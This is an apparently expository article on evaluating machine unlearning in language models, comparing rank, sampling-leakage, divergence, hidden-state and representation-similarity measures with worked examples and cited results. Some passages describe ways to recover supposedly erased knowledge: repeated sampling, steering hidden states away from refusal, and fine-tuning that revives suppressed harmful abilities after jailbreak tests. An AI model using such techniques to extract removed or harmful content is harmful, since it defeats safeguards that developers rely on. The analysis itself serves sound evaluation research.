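Ashuach and colleagues argue that a token's loss of first place doesn't show that a secret is forgotten, because repeated sampling from the top k tokens may still produce it. Their score is the token's rank divided by k, with a maximum of 1, and they set k to 100. A token at rank 30 scores .30, and one at rank 100 or 50,000 scores 1. The cap solves the outlier problem, and the 100 tokens in the table above would average about .02. However, it applies to the rank itself, not the rank change. For a whole secret they take the higher score of its two target tokens, reasoning that one missing token blocks exact recovery. That is fair for a social security number but less so for an email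 address, where a person might guess the missing piece.

On Llama 3 8B, REVS scored 98.9 per cent on invented social security numbers and 59.7 per cent on real email addresses that the model had memorised in pretraining. A variant of NPO scored 38.8 and 24.3 per cent, and RMU scored 13.5 and 15.1 per cent. REVS has an advantage over the other two methods because it edits the quantity that the score measures.

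The researchers also tried to recover the secrets from the inner layers, where they searched both the top 100 and the bottom 100 tokens. An answer at the very end of the list is easy to spot, like Lisbon in model C. So a very large positive rank change doesn't show that forgetting is complete either. Kaleem found models that gave the forgotten answer far less probability than a never-taught model does, but still relearned it much faster.

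### Answers that reappear under random sampling

Chatbots usually sample their tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, so an answer can appear without being at rank 1. How often it appears depends on its probability. In model B, Lisbon is at rank 4 with a probability of .18, so the chance that it appears at least once in ten attempts is 1 − .82¹⁰, or 86 per cent. In model C, where Lisbon is at rank 5, that chance is 1 per cent.

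Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this on unlearned models. They generate 200 answers to each question, score each one against the correct answer, and estimate the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. On TOFU, a separate model scores an answer 1 if it implies the correct one and 0 if not, so the result is the expected share of questions on which at least one of k answers implies the correct one. The next table shows some of their results for Llama 3.2 1B with unrestricted sampling. BLUR-NPO is another unlearning method. RULE, their own method, repeatedly samples from the model and adds the revealing answers to the forget set.

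| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .288 | .635 | .886 |
| Gradient difference | .261 | .570 | .835 |
| NPO | .206 | .476 | .745 |
| Never-taught | .169 | .380 | .622 |
| BLUR-NPO | .109 | .307 | .552 |
| RULE with gradient difference | .001 | .006 | .041 |

The never-taught model, which never saw the facts, still produces the right answer to 62 per cent of the questions within 128 attempts, so most of NPO's 74.5 per cent could be guessing. The evidence of remaining knowledge is the excess over the never-taught model, about 12 percentage points for NPO and 21 for gradient difference. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is therefore too strong. By the same standard, RULE's 4 per cent is severe over-suppression, although it would suit a developer who wants the answer never to appear.

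Leakage depends heavily on the sampling settings. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution, and top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with the number of attempts when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. In the five-city example, model B gives Madrid a probability of 0.24, which already exceeds 0.2, so the model answers Madrid every time, just as it would under greedy decoding. Under such settings, the correct token rarely appears unless it ranks first. With top-p at 1, the model can sample any token, including one at rank 4 or rank 40.

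Greedy decoding may never pick the token that begins the sensitive part of a long answer, but once random sampling picks it, the model gives the rest with high confidence. One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv. After NPO, the model answered Amos Golan under restrictive sampling, as the never-taught model did. With top-p at 1, the most revealing of its 128 answers was the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, while the never-taught model's was still Amos Golan, which suggests that the NPO model retained knowledge from training. A correct answer doesn't always suggest this. Another question, based on a news article, asks which bus route will replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. After NPO, the model produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts, but so did the model that had never been trained on the article.

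## What does KL divergence add, and which two models should it compare?

The log-probability shift and the rank change each follow a single token. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the whole next-token distribution. For two distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, multiplied by its probability under P. A token's contribution can be negative, but the sum over all tokens never is.

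In the five-city example, Lisbon's probability halves from the original model to model A, which contributes .80 × ln 2 = 0.55 to the KL divergence. The probabilities of the other four cities triple, and together they contribute .20 × ln(1/3) = −0.22. The KL divergence is therefore 0.33 nats.

Lisbon's term is its log-probability shift with the sign reversed, multiplied by .80. When the original model is confident of the answer, KL from the original mostly repeats the information in the shift. For model C, Lisbon's term is 5.35, and the other cities' terms lower the total by only 0.32, to 5.03.

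KL adds more when the gold token's probability and rank hardly change. If unlearning left Lisbon's probability at .80 but swapped those of Porto and Oslo, the log-probability shift and the rank change would both be zero, while KL would be 0.13. But you can't tell from KL alone which tokens changed, or whether the right answer became more or less likely, so it can't replace the other two measures.

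### Averaging over an answer

For an answer of several tokens, researchers usually compute KL at each position with teacher forcing, then average over positions and examples. As with the log-probability shift, averaging dilutes a change that affects only a few tokens.

Teacher forcing also tests the models only on continuations of the reference answer. Cho and colleagues avoid this with FADE, which samples 100 whole answers to each question from each of two models and compares each answer's probability under the two models. Averaging the log ratio of these probabilities over one model's samples estimates the KL divergence between the two distributions of whole answers, with that model first. Sampling noise can make an estimate negative, so FADE adds the absolute values of the estimates for both orders, which slightly inflates scores close to zero.

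### The order of the two models

Swapping P and Q changes the result. The next table gives both orders for the example, along with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative.

| First model | Second model | KL, first to second | KL, second to first | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Original | B (never-taught) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Original | C | 5.03 | 1.60 | 0.42 |
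| B (never-taught) | A | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| B (never-taught) | C | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The order matters most for model C. With the original first, the large drop in Lisbon's probability has a weight of .80. With C first, its weight is .001, so nearly all of the KL of 1.60 comes from the cities that gained probability. In general, KL is more sensitive to answers the unlearned model has lost when the original comes first, and to new answers, such as refusals or gibberish, when the unlearned model comes first.

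The names for the two orders are unreliable, so it is safest to write out the order. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, point out that "forward KL" in an earlier unlearning method means the opposite of what it usually does. Zhang and colleagues put the original model first when they measure KL, but the unlearned model first when they list KL as a possible training loss.

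The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M gives every token at least half the probability that P or Q does, so neither P/M nor Q/M can exceed 2, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. This limit keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating an average, but it also hides differences between bad results. If Lisbon's probability in model C fell from .001 to .000001, KL from the original would rise by about 5.5 nats, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would change by less than 0.01.

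### Distance from the original and distance from the target

KL divergence from the original model measures how much unlearning changed the output, while KL divergence from a never-taught model measures how far the output still is from the target. In the example, model C is furthest from the original at 5.03 nats, but the never-taught model is only 0.94 nats from the original, so C has changed far too much.

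The KL divergence from the never-taught model B is 0.22 to A, 0.88 to C and 0.99 to the original model. C is therefore barely closer to the target, B, than the original model it started from. Almost all of C's divergence comes from its over-suppression of Lisbon.

Model A is closer even though Lisbon still ranks first in it, because KL depends only on ratios between probabilities. A gives Lisbon 2.2 times the probability that B does, and no city's probability differs between the two by more than a factor of 2.7. A developer who wants the model never to output Lisbon would prefer C, and KL from a never-taught model is the wrong measure for that purpose.

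A is closer to B than C is partly because KL compares probabilities by their ratios. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is .30 between A and B and .29 between C and B, so C is very slightly closer on that measure. Ratios are better if someone might search the distribution for suspiciously unlikely answers. If only the text the model writes matters, the difference between .18 and .001 deserves less weight than KL gives it.

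Cho and colleagues compared unlearned models with never-taught ones on TOFU. They used five methods to unlearn 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data from Llama 3.1 8B and computed FADE on the forget set. For a baseline, they computed FADE between never-taught models trained with different random seeds, since even these don't match exactly. None of the five methods reached the baseline. NPO levelled off far above it, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away from the never-taught model as training went on.

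One question asks for the profession of an invented author's father. One model that was never taught the answer gave its highest probability, about .30, to his being a professional videographer. Two others, trained with different seeds, gave that answer probabilities of about .06 and .002. All three gave between .15 and .41 to "a respected dermatologist in Taipei". The log-probability of the dermatologist answer was about −30 after NPO and −2,112 after gradient ascent, and the gradient-ascent model just repeated the word "narratives". A model that was never taught a fact spreads its probability over plausible answers, but these unlearned models had lost the plausible answers along with the fact.

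The videographer example also shows why a single never-taught model is an unreliable reference for any one question. Its predictions depend partly on the random seed, so a small KL from it may only reflect the difference between two retrainings with different seeds.

### A moderate distance from the original

A developer without a never-taught model can still compute KL from the original, and it is tempting to treat a larger value on the forget set as better forgetting. Some earlier work even trained models to maximise it. (On the retain set, where little should change, a small value is usually the aim.)

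Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 against maximising KL divergence. They trained Llama 2 7B to unlearn 10 per cent of TOFU over ten epochs and tracked the average KL on the forget set, with the original model as the first argument. The KL grew very rapidly under gradient ascent, with or without extra training on the retain set. It grew much more slowly under negative preference optimisation (NPO) and settled at a moderate level. The NPO models also better matched the model that was never taught the forget set.

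Their evidence that the value can be too small comes from a much simpler experiment, in which a small classifier had to forget 200 artificial data points and keep 1,000 others. At the start, the KL from a retrained classifier to the original was 1.70 nats on the forget set. All but one method brought it below 0.005 within 1,200 steps. The exception, which trained the classifier to give random labels to the forget set, also left it too close to the original. Beyond 1,200 steps, the gradient-ascent methods moved the classifier too far from the original.

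These results are a good reason not to maximise the forget-set KL, but they don't give a target value. What counts as "moderate" depends on how far the never-taught model is from the original, which varies with the question. In the five-city example, the right value is 0.94.

Matching the never-taught model's KL from the original wouldn't be enough to show that an unlearned model had forgotten. Suppose the unlearned model starts its reply with "I", as in "I don't know", 61 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives the five cities in their original proportions. If the original never began with "I", every city's probability has shrunk to 39 per cent of its old value, and KL from the original is −ln .39, or 0.94. The never-taught model is the same distance from the original, but in the unlearned model Lisbon is still eight times as likely as Porto.

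### When the reference is a uniform distribution

Some methods try to match neither the original model nor a never-taught one. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) specifies only what a model should keep, such as medical knowledge, and trains it to forget everything else. The model generates text on its own, and training lowers the probability of that text, which pushes the model's predictions towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Ordinary training on medical examples preserves the medical knowledge.

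To decide whether the model has forgotten how to handle a particular input, they use the following test:

1. Generate 256 tokens in response to the input.
2. Pick 32 of the positions at random.
3. At each one, compute KL from the model's distribution to the uniform distribution, and average the results.
4. Subtract ln V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and take the absolute value.
5. Compare the result with a cutoff of 5.0.

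KL to the uniform distribution equals ln V minus the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The result of step 4 is therefore the average entropy. A distribution closer to uniform has higher entropy, so an input must count as forgotten when this average is above 5.0.

A uniform choice among about 148 tokens has an entropy of 5 nats. Llama 3.2, one of the model families in the experiments, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its maximum entropy is 11.8 nats. An output can therefore pass the test and still be almost 7 nats from uniform.

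A never-taught model would normally fail this test. It has no information about the person, but it can still write a fluent sentence and predict that a city belongs in it. If it gives twelve cities equal probability, its entropy at the position of the city's name is ln 12, or 2.48, and most other positions in the sentence are easier to predict. The outputs that pass are almost always strings of unrelated words, which Sasaki and colleagues replace with a fixed refusal.

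This may be a sensible goal for a specialised assistant. When medical knowledge was the part to keep, attempts to get harmful answers from the unlearned models succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time, even with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Lowering the cutoff to 3.0 or 1.0 barely changed the success rate for Llama 3.2 1B. But that check used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how many legitimate medical questions each cutoff would block.

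High entropy also didn't mean that the model had lost its harmful abilities. After further training on 400 general examples, the attack success rate rose to about 40 per cent, and Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the model had suppressed those abilities without fully erasing them.

### Divergences as training losses

Different divergences often rank models in the same order, as KL and Jensen–Shannon do in the table above. But they can produce quite different models when used as training losses, because their gradients, which determine how strongly each step changes the model, can differ.

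*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". At each position, the target distribution gives all the probability to the refusal's next token. If the model gives this token probability q, the absolute values of the gradient over all the logits sum to 2(1 − q) for KL(target ‖ model) and q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) for Jensen–Shannon divergence.

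| Probability of the refusal token | Gradient size, KL | Gradient size, Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| .001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| .1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| .5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| .9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

At the start of unlearning, the refusal is very unlikely, so the KL gradient is close to its maximum. The retain loss, which trains the model to match the original on the retain set, has no gradient yet because the two models are still identical. It therefore can't counteract the first large steps, and Singh and colleagues found that the model's general quality dropped early and didn't recover. The Jensen–Shannon gradient starts small, which gives the retain loss time to take effect.

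They compared the two losses on Llama 3.2 3B with 100 questions about historical events, and counted a fact as remembered if the model answered any rewording correctly. By this strict test, 1 per cent of the facts remained after training with KL and none after training with Jensen–Shannon. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 60.1 per cent to 51.3 with KL and 56.0 with Jensen–Shannon. An automated judge also compared each model's answers to general requests with the original model's, on a scale where .50 means equal quality. The KL model scored .36 and the Jensen–Shannon model .48.

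Garber and Tirer studied the order of the two distributions in masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden tokens in any order instead of from left to right. The target, called the anchor, is the original model's prediction with the question hidden. In either order, KL is lowest when the model being trained matches the anchor exactly, but the gradients differ. With the anchor first, the gradient on each logit is q − a, where q is the token's probability in the model being trained and a is its probability in the anchor. With the anchor last, the gradient is q × (ln(q/a) − KL), where KL is the current divergence from the model to the anchor.

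With model B's distribution as the anchor and Lisbon at its original probability of .80, Lisbon's gradient is .62 if the anchor comes first in the KL divergence and .44 if it comes last. If the model had memorised Lisbon more firmly, at .999 with the rest split evenly, the gradients would be .82 and .008. Putting the anchor last therefore almost stops training on the tokens the model has memorised most firmly.

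This matters because most forget-set tokens start out in that state. After Garber and Tirer fine-tuned LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, on TOFU, it gave the gold token a probability above .9 at 92.2 per cent of the positions they checked. They then unlearned 10 per cent of TOFU's authors with each order, keeping all other settings the same.

| | Mean gold-token probability, anchor last | Mean gold-token probability, anchor first |
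|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | .960 | .960 |
| After 1 epoch | .951 | .714 |
| After 4 epochs | .633 | .399 |
| After 9 epochs | .552 | .366 |

After four epochs, 29.1 per cent of the gold tokens still had a probability above .99 with the anchor last, compared with 1.2 per cent with the anchor first. More training didn't close the gap. The gradient formulas explain the slow start but not why the two runs settled at different levels. Garber and Tirer attribute that difference to the irregular shape of the loss in a real network. They give no probabilities for a never-taught model in this experiment, so the lower figure shows faster forgetting but not necessarily a better match to the target.

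The two studies seem to disagree about weak gradients, which protected the model in one study and stalled its training in the other. Singh and colleagues blame the damage on the same strong q − a gradient that Garber and Tirer recommend, though with a refusal as the target. The retain loss may explain the difference. Garber and Tirer use ordinary training on the correct retain-set answers, which counteracts the forgetting gradient from the first step, and their retain-set answers were better with the stronger gradient. The targets also differ, since a fixed refusal is much further from a model's normal output than a spread of plausible tokens. The best divergence probably depends on the rest of the training set-up, but neither study varied these factors separately.

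A good score on the quantity a method optimises is weak evidence of forgetting, even when that quantity is a divergence. The entropy test in *Exclusive Unlearning* measures almost exactly what the method trains. Singh and colleagues' KL model learned its refusal target well enough to reveal only 1 per cent of the facts, but after fine-tuning on unrelated data it again answered 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 3 per cent for the Jensen–Shannon model. A fairer test uses a measure and wordings that were not used in training. Even a low KL from a model that was never taught the facts can mislead if the test covers only the training phrasings.

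## What does the cosine similarity of hidden states show?

Hidden-state cosine compares the vectors from which the two models compute their predictions. At one layer and one token position, the original model computes a hidden state h and the unlearned model computes h′. Then

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

where h · h′ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |h| is the length of h. A model with 28 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens gives 560 cosines, one for each layer and position.

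Hidden states can differ more than a high cosine suggests. If h and h′ have the same length, the distance between them is √(2 − 2cos) times that length.

| Cosine | Angle | Distance as a share of length |
|---|---|---|
| .999 | 2.6° | 4% |
| .99 | 8.1° | 14% |
| .95 | 18.2° | 32% |
| .90 | 25.8° | 45% |
| .50 | 60° | 100% |

The model's answer can change even when the cosine at the last layer is .99, which corresponds to a turn of 8.1°. In the five-city example, Lisbon's logit is 2.08 higher than Porto's. Suppose the rescaled final hidden state has length 10, and subtracting Porto's unembedding row from Lisbon's gives a vector of length 2. Turning the hidden state 8.1° directly away from that vector puts Lisbon's logit about 0.75 below Porto's. Turning it by the same angle in another direction might leave both logits unchanged.

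### Averaging over positions

The most useful position to compare is usually the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from there. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the change. If the cosine is 1 at 19 positions and 0 at the last one, the mean is .95. Many of those 19 positions may come before the person's name, and in a left-to-right model the hidden states there can't depend on the name.

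Some researchers average the hidden states before computing a single cosine, which can hide a change completely. Suppose the hidden states at two positions both start at (1, 0), and unlearning moves one to (.6, .8) and the other to (.6, −.8). The cosine between the old and new states is .6 at each position. But the average hidden state goes from (1, 0) to (.6, 0), and the cosine between those averages is 1.

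### What the angle leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the cosine between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 1. At the last layer of a language model, a difference in length matters little because the model rescales the final hidden state before computing the logits. It can matter in a middle layer, because each later layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives. If that state is twice as long, the later additions count for half as much. Reporting the ratio of the two lengths next to the cosine would show the change in length.

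A low cosine doesn't mean that information is gone, either. Rotating (3, 4) by a quarter turn gives (−4, 3), and the cosine between them is 0 because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, but a quarter turn back recovers the original vector. If unlearning rotated every hidden state in a layer this way, all the cosines would be 0, but the hidden states for any two inputs would be as far apart as before. The next layer would probably produce nonsense, since training fitted its weights to the old directions. Building the reverse rotation into those weights would restore the old model.

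### Why raw cosines run high

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 220/221, or about .995. The difference between the vectors is unchanged, but the large component they now share makes the angle between them small.

Hidden states in language models often have a large part in common, a property called anisotropy. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found that even the hidden states for pairs of unrelated questions had high cosines. A cosine of .95 between the hidden states of an original and an unlearned model is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. It is a small change if two unrelated questions in the original model typically have a cosine of .40, but if they typically have a cosine of .95, unlearning has changed the hidden state as much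 as switching to a different question would.

Centring removes the part that hidden states share by subtracting their average over many inputs. For example, if four inputs have hidden states (11, 10), (10, 11), (9, 10) and (10, 9), the average is (10, 10), and the centred states are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

| Pair of inputs | Raw cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 10) and (10, 11) | .995 | 0 |
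| (11, 10) and (9, 10) | .995 | −1 |

The raw cosines can't tell a right angle from opposite directions, but the centred ones can.

When comparing two models, the cosine also depends on which average is subtracted. Suppose unlearning adds (5, −5) to all four hidden states, so (11, 10) becomes (16, 5). The raw cosine between these two is .91. Subtracting the original model's average from both gives .77. Subtracting each model's own average gives exactly 1, because the average shifts by the same amount as every hidden state. If unlearning works by adding the same shift to the hidden states of every forget-set question, centring each model separately would hide it.

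### Reading the cosine by depth

Plotting the cosine against layer number shows where the two models start to diverge. Xiang and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B, using TOFU translated from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned the model on the facts in one or more languages, then used direct preference optimisation to make it forget 1 per cent of TOFU's fictional authors. This trained it to prefer a refusal such as "I'm not sure" to the correct answer. When both the fine-tuning and the unlearning were in English, the model's score for giving the correct meaning fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100.

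The researchers gave each model the forget-set questions before and after unlearning and compared the hidden states at the last token. The cosines were very high through about the first two thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger dip for Chinese, and then fell sharply. The researchers also scaled both hidden states to length 1 and measured the distance between them, which grew in the same late layers. That distance equals √(2 − 2cos), so it doesn't independently confirm the cosine result.

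Xiang and colleagues infer that unlearning mainly changes how the model puts retrieved knowledge into words, and leaves the knowledge itself largely intact. Another of their experiments supports the first part of this inference. When they asked the English-taught Qwen model questions in German, telling it to answer in English raised its score by 61 points, so it could evidently retrieve many facts that it couldn't express in German. Without that instruction, the hidden states for a question and its translation also diverged mainly in the late layers, even before any unlearning.

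You would expect the cosine to fall in the later layers whenever a model changes its answer. The last hidden state determines the next token, so it must change if the model starts its reply with "I'm" instead of a name. Unchanged hidden states in the earlier layers don't prove that the fact is still there, because the model may not retrieve it until a later layer. Suppose a 28-layer model retrieves a birthplace at layer 20, and unlearning erases it from that layer's weights. The cosine would be 1 up to layer 19 and then fall, even though the erasure was genuine.

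A never-taught model would help to separate these explanations, but Xiang and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the base model, which had not been trained on TOFU. Unlearning didn't return the hidden states to where they were in the base model, and they took this as support for suppression. That argument is weak because a model trained on all the other TOFU authors would also differ from the base model, despite never having seen the forget set.

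### Reversing the shift

Their better evidence comes from changing the hidden states while the model runs, a technique called steering. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose some other authors from the retain set and unlearn them from the fine-tuned model, which produces an auxiliary model.
2. Ask both of these models English questions about those authors. Find how the hidden states differ at each layer, and scale that difference to length 1. This gives the direction in which unlearning moves a hidden state.
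3. Ask the first unlearned model about the authors it was meant to forget, and subtract this direction from its hidden states in three consecutive layers.

Steering recovered about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in a second model, Gemma2-9B. Random directions of the same size helped much less. Since the steering direction came from other authors, it couldn't have supplied the missing facts. The direction also worked in the other four languages, which suggests that much of the effect of unlearning was to add a similar shift to many questions.

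These percentages are upper estimates of what an attacker could recover, because the researchers chose the strength of the steering and the number of layers by testing on the forget set. The push was also large. For English and Chinese, it was half the length of the hidden state, which would lower the cosine to .89 in a single layer if applied at a right angle. Some of the recovery may also be guessing, since steering a model away from refusing makes it attempt an answer. Kim and colleagues found that a model never taught the TOFU material still gave specific information on nearly a quarter of the questions. Guessing is unlikely to account for a 90 per cent recovery, though, so the result for Gemma is strong evidence of suppression.

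### Changes in the middle layers

If the cosine falls in the middle layers, unlearning has changed an earlier stage of the computation, but this doesn't necessarily mean the unlearning was more thorough. RMU, for example, trains the forget-set hidden states at one layer to approach a random vector, so a sharp drop at that layer is expected.

If the training succeeded perfectly, every forget-set input would have the same random vector as its hidden state at that layer, so nobody could tell from it which question the model had read. If the training fell slightly short, each hidden state might be the random vector plus a small remainder that still depends on the question. The raw cosine with the original hidden state would be low in both cases, but subtracting the random vector would leave nothing in the first case and the remainder in the second.

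A change in the middle layers suggests where to look for remaining knowledge, for example with linear probes or activation patching, but it can't show how much is left.

### Same outputs, different hidden states

Two models can make identical predictions from different hidden states. *Erased, but Not Gone*, a study of image classifiers, proves this by construction. Suppose a classifier's last step multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W to get the logits, and there is a non-zero vector z for which Wz = 0. Adding z to a never-taught classifier's hidden state for every forget-set image changes those hidden states but leaves the logits the same, because W(h + z) = Wh.

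Suppose W returns the first two entries of a three-entry hidden state. The hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) then both give logits of 2 and 1, but their cosine is only .41. Anyone who can read the third entry can tell the models apart. If a model stored a trace of the forgotten data in the third entry, no test of its outputs on those images would find it.

The paper calls the theorem modest, and the theorem shows only that such a pair of models can exist. It also doesn't transfer directly to the last layer of a language model. A classifier with ten classes and several hundred entries in its hidden state must have many nonzero vectors z that W maps to zero. A language model usually has far more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its hidden state, so its unembedding may not map any nonzero vector to zero. The rotation example leads to the same conclusion for the middle layers, because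 a model could rotate its hidden states and undo the rotation in the weights applied to them.

### Same hidden states, different outputs

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) find in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that many leading unlearning methods appear to work mainly because the classifier no longer fits the hidden states it receives. They call this feature–classifier misalignment. The hidden states still separate the forgotten class from the others, and a new linear classifier trained on them recovers nearly the original accuracy.

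They also show that changing only the classifier can bring accuracy on the forgotten class close to zero while preserving accuracy on the other classes. They prove this assuming that the original model has reached neural collapse, where the hidden states for each class cluster tightly around that class's average, and confirm the result by fine-tuning only the classifier.

In that experiment, every hidden state that enters the classifier is identical to the original model's, as in the frozen layers of Kaleem's models, so the cosine similarity between the two is exactly 1. The equivalent in a language model would be changing only the unembedding.

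### Comparing many inputs with centred kernel alignment

Cosine misses the fact that a rotation preserves information because it compares the two models one input at a time. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model arranges a whole set of inputs:

1. Collect the hidden states for n inputs at one layer of each model, and centre them by subtracting each model's own average. Call the resulting matrices X and Y, with one row per input.
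2. Multiply each matrix by its transpose. The result, XXᵀ or YYᵀ, is an n × n table containing the dot product of every pair of inputs.
3. Treat the two tables as long vectors and compute the cosine between them.

Rotating all the hidden states together, or doubling their length, leaves CKA at 1. For example, if the four centred hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are each rotated by a quarter turn, the cosine between each state and its rotated version is 0, but CKA is 1 because the dot products among the four states stay the same. If unlearning instead sets the second entry of all four to zero, the second and fourth states become identical and CKA falls to .71.

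However, CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which the inputs differ most. Suppose the four hidden states were (10, 0), (0, 1), (−10, 0) and (0, −1). Setting the second entry to zero destroys the same distinction as before, but CKA is now .99995. One person's birthplace probably accounts for a tiny part of the variation in a language model's hidden states, so CKA could stay close to 1 even after unlearning had completely removed the birthplace from them.

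Xiang and colleagues chose cosine over CKA because they wanted to know how much each question's hidden state had moved. CKA doesn't measure this for individual questions, and because it centres each model separately, it also removes any shift common to all of them. The two measures are most useful together, because a low cosine with a high CKA suggests a shared shift or a rotation, while low values of both mean that the arrangement of the inputs has changed too.

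### Principal components and recovery

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) combines CKA with measures based on principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its centred hidden states vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine between a layer's first principal component in the original model and its first principal component in the unlearned model. It ignores every other direction, so it gives even less information about individual facts than CKA does.

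PCA similarity can also fall when little has changed. If the hidden states vary almost equally along two perpendicular directions, a small change can swap which direction has the larger variance, and the similarity drops from 1 to 0. Xu and colleagues' theoretical analysis implies the same, since their estimate of the change in angle divides the size of the disturbance by the gap between the two largest variances.

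They therefore also track how far the average hidden state moves in the plane of the original model's first two principal components. The mean PCA distance is this distance averaged over the layers. It is measured in the units of the hidden states, so it has no fixed maximum.

Xu and colleagues then sort the results of unlearning into four regimes, based on whether the forgetting is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses along with performance on the forget set, and reversible if brief fine-tuning restores performance on the forget set. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible and not catastrophic.

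In one experiment, Yi-6B received a single request to forget a set of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. Gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 65.4 per cent. CKA and PCA similarity stayed close to 1 in nearly every layer, and fine-tuning on the forget set restored most of the accuracy. The paper calls this reversible and non-catastrophic. But at 65.4 per cent accuracy the model had not forgotten very much, so it is unsurprising that its hidden states were largely unchanged.

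The next table shows the results after many consecutive unlearning requests. Each cell gives the value after unlearning, then after relearning. The original model scored 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set. WAGLE restricts gradient difference to the most influential weights.

| Unlearning method and learning rate | Data for relearning | Forget accuracy, % | Retain accuracy, % | Mean PCA distance, forget set |
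|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | Forget set | 0.05 → 2.1 | 0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | Forget set | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000003 | Forget set | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| WAGLE, 0.00002 | Half the retain set | 37.8 → 46.9 | 55.9 → 58.3 | 11.8 → 9.0 |
| WAGLE, 0.00004 | Unrelated data | 27.8 → 31.5 | 51.4 → 53.5 | 26.0 → 24.6 |

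All three gradient-ascent models had lost most of their accuracy on both sets, but only the first failed to recover. Its PCA distance was more than ten times the others', and Xu and colleagues therefore argue that the distance can predict recovery before any relearning. It did in this comparison, but the first model could hardly relearn the forget set even when trained on it directly, and its retain accuracy stayed below 2 per cent. Its large distance therefore reflected general damage to the model rather than thorough removal of particular facts.

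The prediction also depends on the data used for relearning. The second gradient-ascent model and the first WAGLE model had almost the same distance, 11.5 and 11.8. The gradient-ascent model recovered completely after relearning from the forget set, while the WAGLE model relearned from half the retain set and regained only 9 of the 41 points it had lost. The difference may lie in the relearning data as much as in the models. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to comparisons with a fixed source of data and a fixed amount of relearning, which excludes this pair.

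They present the WAGLE models as examples of seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. Whether it is irreversible remains uncertain because neither model was retrained on the forget set, and in the main experiments a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance. However, retraining on the forget set could teach the facts again instead of reviving them. Telling the two apart would require a comparison with a model that was never taught the facts and was given the same fine-tuning.

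The boundaries between the regimes are also imprecise. Xu and colleagues cite NPO after six requests as a case of easily recovered forgetting, but relearning did not raise its forget accuracy, which was 71.6 per cent after unlearning and 71.2 per cent after relearning.

### Moving in the same direction as retraining

The cosine between the original and unlearned models' hidden states measures change, but not whether the change was the right one. *Erased, but Not Gone* instead takes the cosine between two shifts in the average hidden state over a set of images. The shift caused by unlearning is the unlearned model's average minus the original model's, and the shift caused by retraining is a never-taught model's average minus the original model's. A cosine of 1 means that unlearning moved the average in exactly the same direction as retraining.

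In the main experiment, the researchers made ResNet-18, a small image classifier, forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They trained ten never-taught models with different random seeds and averaged the cosine over them. They used an eleventh to measure how closely two retrainings agree. After unlearning, each model in the table below classified almost none of the forgotten images correctly. To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on five of those images until it recognised at least 90 per cent of test images from the class.

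| Model | Cosine of shifts, forget set | Cosine of shifts, retain set | CKA with never-taught models, forget set | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught | .956 | .543 | .800 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | .925 | −.280 | .517 | 4–5 |
| SSD | .884 | −.336 | .603 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | .849 | .064 | .630 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
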